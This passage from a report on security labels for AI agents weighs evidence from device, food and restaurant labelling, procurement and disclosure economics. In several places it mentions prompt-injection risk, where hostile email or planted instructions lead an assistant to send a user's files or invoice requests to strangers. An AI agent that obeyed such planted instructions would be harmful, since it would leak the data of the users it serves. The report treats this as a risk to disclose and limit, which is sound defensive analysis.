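In *IoT Marketplace* (2021), Gopavaram, Dev and colleagues came closer to a real purchase. Each participant received a $25 gift card to buy a smart plug and kept whatever was left. All the plugs had the same features, and those with better privacy ratings cost more. Every participant saw the same padlock ratings, but half started on a page of the most private plugs and half on a page of the least private. Participants could switch pages with a click.

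People who started with the most private plugs were more likely to pay extra for privacy. Those who started with the least private ones had the same information but did not consistently choose privacy, so the shop's layout changed how people used the ratings. Because everyone saw ratings, the experiment can't show how much the ratings themselves affected choices. The ratings also covered privacy rather than security.

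The same participants also chose a camera and a fitness tracker without buying them, and the starting page affected those choices even more. This is direct but limited evidence that people behave differently when they have to pay.

### What shops sell

Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, obtained sales figures from a large Dutch online shop for January 2019 to August 2023. They matched 385 cameras, printers, speakers and watches with security and privacy scores from the Dutch consumers' association, which tests devices in laboratories. With price, user ratings and several other factors held constant, a device that scored about 1.5 points higher on the ten-point scale sold 56% more. The link was strongest among cheap devices and faded at higher prices.

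The figure doesn't establish that buyers reward security, and Vetrivel and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Without the adjustments, scores and sales were almost unrelated. One adjustment holds constant the number of reviews on the shop's own site, which can distort the comparison because that number is largely a result of sales. The model also doesn't account for brand, and a well-known company may both secure its devices better and sell more of them. Most of the product pages gave shoppers little information about security, so it is hard to see how the scores could have guided them.

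The study also includes something close to a label. Since 2020, Dutch online shops have agreed to tell buyers how long a smart device will receive updates. Devices with complete information on the shop's site sold 69% more than the study's model would otherwise predict. This result is statistically weak because it is significant only at the 10% level, and most researchers require 5%. Higher sales may also have led to more complete information, if sellers take more care over the pages of their bestsellers. The information was also poor. The researchers compared 417 product listings between this shop and Amazon's Dutch site. Only 18 had complete information on both, and the two sites disagreed about the support period for all 18.

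There seems to be no published study of how the Singaporean, Finnish or German label has affected sales. Chiang and colleagues observe that these schemes have been too new to provide data on how well their designs work. Singapore has issued hundreds of labels, but that number is not evidence of how shoppers respond to them. After about six years of labelling, a scheme operator could have compared a product's sales before and after it gained a label with those of similar unlabelled products.

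### How far the experiments may overstate the effect

BETA cites a review of earlier research suggesting that studies like its own overstate willingness to pay by about 21%. Correcting for this lowers the premium for a labelled television from about A$350 to about A$290, which still seems far too high for a small label on the box.

The larger problem is probably that many shoppers won't notice the label. The experiments showed people a few unbranded products with a price, a short list of features and a prominent label. Shops also show brands, reviews, discounts and delivery times. If a label made people who noticed it 19 percentage points more likely to choose a product, but only one shopper in five noticed it, the effect across all shoppers would be about 4 points.

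Labels in other markets give a rough idea of how labels affect what people buy with their own money. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 paper that revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A, barely changed at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. New York City made chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008. Bryan Bollinger, Leslie and Alan Sorensen compared Starbucks sales there with sales in Boston and Philadelphia, and found that the average New York purchase contained about 6% fewer calories once the counts were posted.

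Both effects are useful, but much smaller than most of the device experiments suggest. A security label on an agent could easily have an even smaller effect, because it may lack the advantages these two labels had. They were compulsory, customers saw them just before ordering, and most people already knew that dirty kitchens and high-calorie food could harm them.

### What carries over to agents

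The device experiments mostly kept security separate from usefulness. A smart plug with four padlocks on its label turned on a lamp just as well as a plug with one. With agents, limits that protect users often remove something they want. An assistant that can send messages only to approved addresses is safer, but it can't answer a new client.

In the coupon study, the premium for security disappeared in both choices of this kind. Participants considered multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, safer than a password, but they would not pay more for it because it was less convenient. They also thought a device with no cloud storage was less risky than one with anonymous cloud storage, but they would pay about $7.50 less for it because they wanted the storage. A label may therefore do more to help people choose between equally capable assistants than to persuade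 them to accept a less capable one.

Price premiums from device studies are also hard to apply to subscriptions. A 20% premium of $12 on a speaker that lasts four years comes to $3 a year. If people instead think in proportions, a 20% premium on a $10 monthly subscription comes to $24 a year. The device studies don't show which figure is the better guide for a subscription.

Many people will never compare agents, because the agent comes as a free feature of a browser or office program they already use. They only decide whether to switch it on and what to connect to it. A label on the sales page can't help with those decisions, and BETA expects device labels to have little influence after purchase. This makes it more important to repeat the relevant panel entries in the agent's settings.

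The smart plug experiment suggests that the starting point matters there too. If an agent starts with narrow access and the settings page shows what each added permission would expose, users may be more reluctant to widen that access than to narrow a broad default. This is a guess from a study of shopping pages, and people who want their agent to finish a task may approve wider access anyway, as Anthropic's users usually did with permission prompts.

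Label designers will need to test their wording on ordinary users. In the coupon study, 60% of participants misunderstood "no access control", mostly taking it to mean that the manufacturer had no control over the device. "Identifiable cloud storage" misled 53%, many of whom thought it meant only they could log in. Users are unlikely to understand terms like "sandbox" and "prompt injection" any better.

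No published study seems to have measured whether a security label or warning changes which AI product people choose. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released figures on whether its "Elevated Risk" labels change which features users turn on. The closest evidence comes from app stores, and it suggests that long panels may have little effect. According to Gopavaram and colleagues, earlier research found that simple icons influenced which apps people chose, but few people read or understood written lists of permissions. Kqiku and Reinhardt cite a study in which iPhone users had trouble finding and interpreting Apple's privacy labels.

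The effect of a label on which AI agents people buy would be easy to test, because a website can show the label to a random half of its visitors. Suppose 10% of buyers on a site selling several assistants normally choose one with strict limits. The site would need about 3,800 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. A month later, it could check which buyers had loosened those limits.

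## How organisations buy and how sellers respond

A company buying an agent for 200 employees can question the seller, read its audit reports, change the contract and decline to buy if the answers are poor, while the consultant can do very little of this. A label may therefore matter more to organisations than to households. A seller that changes its agent to win a large customer may also improve it for everyone else.

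### From the questionnaire to the contract

Suppose a law firm is considering the consultant's assistant for its 200 lawyers. The firm's security staff first check what data the assistant would handle, because a tool that reads client mail needs a closer look than one that books meeting rooms. They send the seller a questionnaire that may have hundreds of questions, and they read the seller's SOC 2 report and any test summaries. If the answers are acceptable, the firm negotiates a contract. When it next renews its cyber insurance, it may have to describe the controls on the assistant to its insurer.

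| Step | What a label could supply | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting products by risk | What the agent can read, change and send | Decide which client files it may touch |
| Questionnaire | Standard answers on access, limits, logs and retention | Ask about the seller's staff, finances and suppliers |
| Certificates and tests | Who attacked which version, with which tools on | Read the full report and check its scope |
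| Contract | Dated statements that the seller can promise are true | Negotiate notice periods and damages |
| Insurance | Exact wording for the application form | Confirm that its own settings match |

A label would save the most work on the questionnaire. A seller with 500 business customers may have to answer the same question about logs 500 times, in slightly different wordings. With a label, it would answer once, in public, where the consultant could read it too. But the panel describes the product as sold. If the firm connects the assistant to its document archive, its staff have to assess that connection themselves.

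The firm could attach the panel to the contract and have the seller promise that every entry is true and that it will give 30 days' notice before changing one. A false entry would then be a breach of contract, which is usually easier to prove than deception. The firm's lawyers would need to check that no other clause cancels the promise, as OpenAI's warranty exclusion for "Elevated Risk" features might.

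A buyer that relies on vague security claims can also lose its insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only to protect the firewall. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy. The law firm could make a similar mistake by copying "runs in a secure sandbox" into its own insurance application.

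The US government has its own versions of these steps. FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, has a new, faster process called 20x. Perplexity is the first company to complete it in full at the class closest to the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). An agency that wanted Perplexity's Comet browser would still have to check whether the certificate covers it. The General Services Administration, which arranges many federal purchases, has also issued contract terms for AI that agencies can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

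### How well large buyers use security information

There seems to be little published evidence on whether questionnaires or certificates lead organisations to safer products. The closest is *Internet of Things* (2026), in which GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined how 22 US civilian agencies keep track of connected devices. The White House budget office had required the agencies to list these devices by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 had made a list, 11 were maintaining one, and 10 had recorded all the required information. Only seven had done all three.

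An agency without a list of its devices can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw or a withdrawn label affects something it already owns. Agencies can also waive the security rules for a particular device, and GAO found that none had reported doing so. Perhaps every purchase complied, but given the state of the lists, it seems at least as likely that some agencies weren't checking. The audit is only indirect evidence, since it covered devices and record-keeping rather than AI agents and purchases, but it suggests that large buyers won't necessarily use security information just because they're told to collect it. AI agents may be even harder to list than devices, because an employee can install one in minutes.

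Some organisations do not buy when they lack information. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute think tank, reports that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agent projects. Mahmood wants faster adoption, which gives him some reason to emphasise these delays, but NIST's summary of the comments it received also found that security threats hold back adoption. If so, sellers of well-contained agents are losing sales that a credible label could win back.

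### Purchasing mandates

A government can require a label on the products it buys even if ordinary shoppers don't care about the label. The Biden administration planned to do this with the Cyber Trust Mark. Anne Neuberger told Cybersecurity Dive that the aim was to "signal and prime the pump" with the government's own technology purchases.

President Trump kept the plan in a June 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order directs the agencies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, to take steps towards a new requirement. Under it, vendors that sell consumer connected devices to the government would have to put the mark on them by 4 January 2027.

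That deadline is a month away, and there is no sign of a rule to implement the requirement. Geller reports that the FCC is still asking the public how the mark should look and where it should go. No labelled products are on sale, so an agency that enforced the requirement on time would have nothing eligible to buy.

The mandate would also leave out equipment built for large offices because, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the mark is for products intended mainly for consumers. A camera maker that sells agencies only its professional range could ignore the mark.

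Public buyers of agents needn't wait for a finished scheme. An agency could put the panel's questions in its tender documents and reject any bid that leaves one blank. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows this.

Singapore has required security labels on routers for years, but the effect on security is hard to establish. In July 2022, 148 of the 176 labels that CSA had issued were at Level 1, and more than half of all labels were for routers, according to *Security in the Billions* (Mitchell, Rowley and Sherman, 2022). No product then had a Level 3 label. Most makers were doing the minimum at that stage, many of them because the label was compulsory.

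The government has since decided to raise the compulsory minimum for routers from Level 1 to Level 2. MDDI explains that Level 1 doesn't protect them well enough against attacks on encryption, authentication and stored data. One clear advantage of a mandate is that the government can tighten it once makers are used to it. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested such a step in 2022, along with compulsory labels for cameras, connected toys and smart locks, but labels for those products remain voluntary.

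A representative of CSA told Cybersecurity Magazine that the agency tracks the number of labelled products, public awareness of the scheme and the number of infected devices. An international operation against a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, identified about 2,700 infected devices in Singapore. CSA hopes the number will fall as more people use labelled products. This single count can't show a trend or whether labelled routers were infected less often than unlabelled ones. Mitchell and colleagues asked CSA to publish a review of the scheme's effects, but none seems to have appeared.

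### Why silence should count against a seller

In theory, a label might work without a mandate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sensible buyers can force nearly all sellers to disclose by assuming the worst of those that don't.

Suppose four sellers offer assistants that would be worth $120, $100, $80 and $60 to a buyer who knew how secure each one was. Each seller can publish a truthful label for free or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average:

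($120 + $100 + $80 + $60) / 4 = $90

The sellers of the $120 and $100 assistants can get a better price by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent seller's assistant is worth either $80 or $60, and offer $70. The seller of the $80 assistant therefore publishes too. That leaves only the $60 assistant, so buyers offer $60 for it even though its seller has disclosed nothing.

The result changes if publishing is expensive. Suppose the label requires an outside test that costs the seller $15 per sale. The seller of the $120 assistant still publishes and keeps $105. Buyers then offer $80 for an unlabelled assistant, the average value of the other three, so the seller of the $100 assistant publishes and keeps $85. Buyers now offer $70 for an unlabelled assistant. The seller of the $80 assistant would keep only $65 by publishing, so it doesn't publish. Half the assistants remain unlabelled,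 even though every buyer has reasoned correctly.

Legal risk, like a testing fee, can deter makers of good products from using a label. The FCC declined to give makers that use the Cyber Trust Mark a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits over the security of their products. A careful maker might therefore avoid the mark because its lawyers don't want a public promise about security, so the lack of a mark doesn't prove that a product is bad.

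### What people make of silence in experiments

Even when disclosure is free, the theory depends on buyers being suspicious enough of sellers who don't disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number and decides whether to show it to a receiver, who then guesses it. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, but the sender earns more for a high one. Senders can hide the number but can't lie about it, so a receiver who isn't shown the number should guess very low.

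Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers, so senders benefited from hiding low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers hid more.

In the example with four sellers, suppose that buyers treat every unlabelled assistant as average and go on offering $90 for it:

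| True value | If buyers assume the worst of silence | If buyers treat silence as average |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | Publishes, sells for $120 | Publishes, sells for $120 |
| $100 | Publishes, sells for $100 | Publishes, sells for $100 |
| $80 | Publishes, sells for $80 | Stays silent, sells for $90 |
| $60 | Stays silent, sells for $60 | Stays silent, sells for $90 |

Trusting buyers overpay by $30 for the least secure product. Some people in the coupon study reasoned this way, assuming that a speaker without a label was like others on the market.

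Jin and colleagues observed this lack of scepticism without repeated feedback, so experience might correct it. But buyers of agents can expect very little feedback, because they may never learn of a theft. A company's security staff are better placed because they compare many products and can make it a rule to treat a blank as the worst permitted answer.

A voluntary label will therefore probably attract the sellers that have the least to hide, and the rest will lose less business than they should. Compulsory disclosure deals with this directly. If that isn't possible, a scheme can make it easier for buyers to notice when a seller hasn't disclosed something. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, argues that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". The registry could have a page for every widely used agent and mark each empty entry "seller has not answered".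 Online shops could show the same empty panel beside the completed ones.

### Do products change when few people read the label?

A label can change a product even if most customers ignore it. Suppose the law firm would provide 40% of the seller's revenue, but refuses to buy the assistant because the label says it can email strangers. The seller may restrict whom the assistant can email to win the contract. If it ships the same version to everyone, the consultant also gets the restriction, even without reading the label.

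The seller might instead limit the rule to its business edition. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations about four months before it began extending the feature to personal accounts. Small customers may get the protection that large customers demand later, or only at a higher price.

The best measurements of how makers respond to labels come from food. Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) describes an analysis that pooled 60 studies, a few of which measured the food itself. Labelling was associated with 64% less artificial trans fat in products, based on three studies, and 9% less sodium, based on four. The plausible range for the sodium reduction is wide, from under 1% to about 17%. The analysis found no significant change in calories, saturated fat or sugar, though few studies had measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, one of the researchers, suggests that companies can change additives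 more easily than ingredients that occur naturally in food.

Chile's warning labels seem to have had a broader effect. Products there must carry a warning if their concentration of sugar or calories exceeds a set limit. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that companies reformulated many products. Shoppers also switched from products with warnings to products without them, mainly where they had wrongly believed a product was healthy. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the labels benefited consumers by the equivalent of 1.8% of their total spending. *Food Labeling Policies*, a related study by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, found that people consumed 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories. The amount of reformulation varied by type of food, probably because some recipes cost more to change than others.

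If agents are like other labelled products, sellers will change what is easiest to change. With ordinary programming, they can make access tokens expire sooner, restrict who an agent can send information to, or let users open the log. Making the model itself resist planted instructions is much harder, and a label may do little to speed that up. This is another reason to use the panel's space for access and enforcement.

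No published study seems to have measured whether devices became more secure after a labelling scheme began. CSA monitors whether labelled products are moving to higher levels, but its representative gave Cybersecurity Magazine no figures. ASUS has certified many of its routers above the compulsory level, and one of its product directors told Tech360.tv that certification can improve the brand's reputation with consumers, businesses and partners. A router can move from Level 1 to Level 2 because its maker has improved it, or only because the maker has declared and documented what it already did. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to test the same product lines before and after they gained a label.

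### Better labels without better products

Barahona and colleagues also found that Chilean products bunched at the limits. If the limit is 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams, a company has a strong reason to cut a cereal's sugar from 11 grams to 9.9, but no reason to go further. It also has little reason to cut a cereal's sugar from 30 grams to 20, because the cereal would still carry the warning.

An agent's seller can design to a label in the same way. If the panel accepts "mail server rule" as an answer for what limits email recipients, a seller could write a rule that blocks a few known criminal addresses and allows everyone else. The entry would be true, but the planted request for an invoice would still work. The panel should state whom the rule allows ("only contacts the user has approved") as well as what enforces it. The operator could also check its registry for bunching, where many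 sellers' answers only just meet the definition of a good entry. If it finds any, the definition probably needs to change.

Sellers can also move risky features outside the label's scope. If the label excluded third-party components, as the Cyber Trust Mark does, the assistant's seller could remove the mail tool, have a partner publish it as an add-on and offer it to every new user on the first screen. The panel would truthfully read "cannot send email", even though most customers used an assistant that could. To prevent this, the label should cover any add-on that the seller recommends, installs or needs for a task it advertises. Anything else a user connects can stay off the label, as long as the access entry shows that users can connect it.

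If the label were required only for consumer products, a seller could also avoid it by calling its agent a business tool and still sell it to freelancers. The label should apply to any agent that an individual can buy without negotiating a contract.

A seller may also use warnings to shift responsibility to the user. Printing "The assistant can make mistakes. Check every message before it is sent" takes little effort, while a rule limiting who the assistant can message takes work and may annoy customers. After a theft, the seller can point to the warning and blame the consultant for not checking. Users are unlikely to check every message, given how readily they approve permission prompts.

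Disclosure may even make some people behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped estimators judge the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when the estimators had been told about the conflict of interest, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A seller that has printed a warning about hostile email might similarly feel less obliged to limit the agent's mail tool, though the experiment's setting was very different from software sales.

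Listing the seller's own protection next to each warning on the panel can make this tactic less attractive. When the consultant reads "A hostile email could make it send your files to a stranger. Limit on recipients: none", they learn about the risk and see that the seller has left them to manage it.
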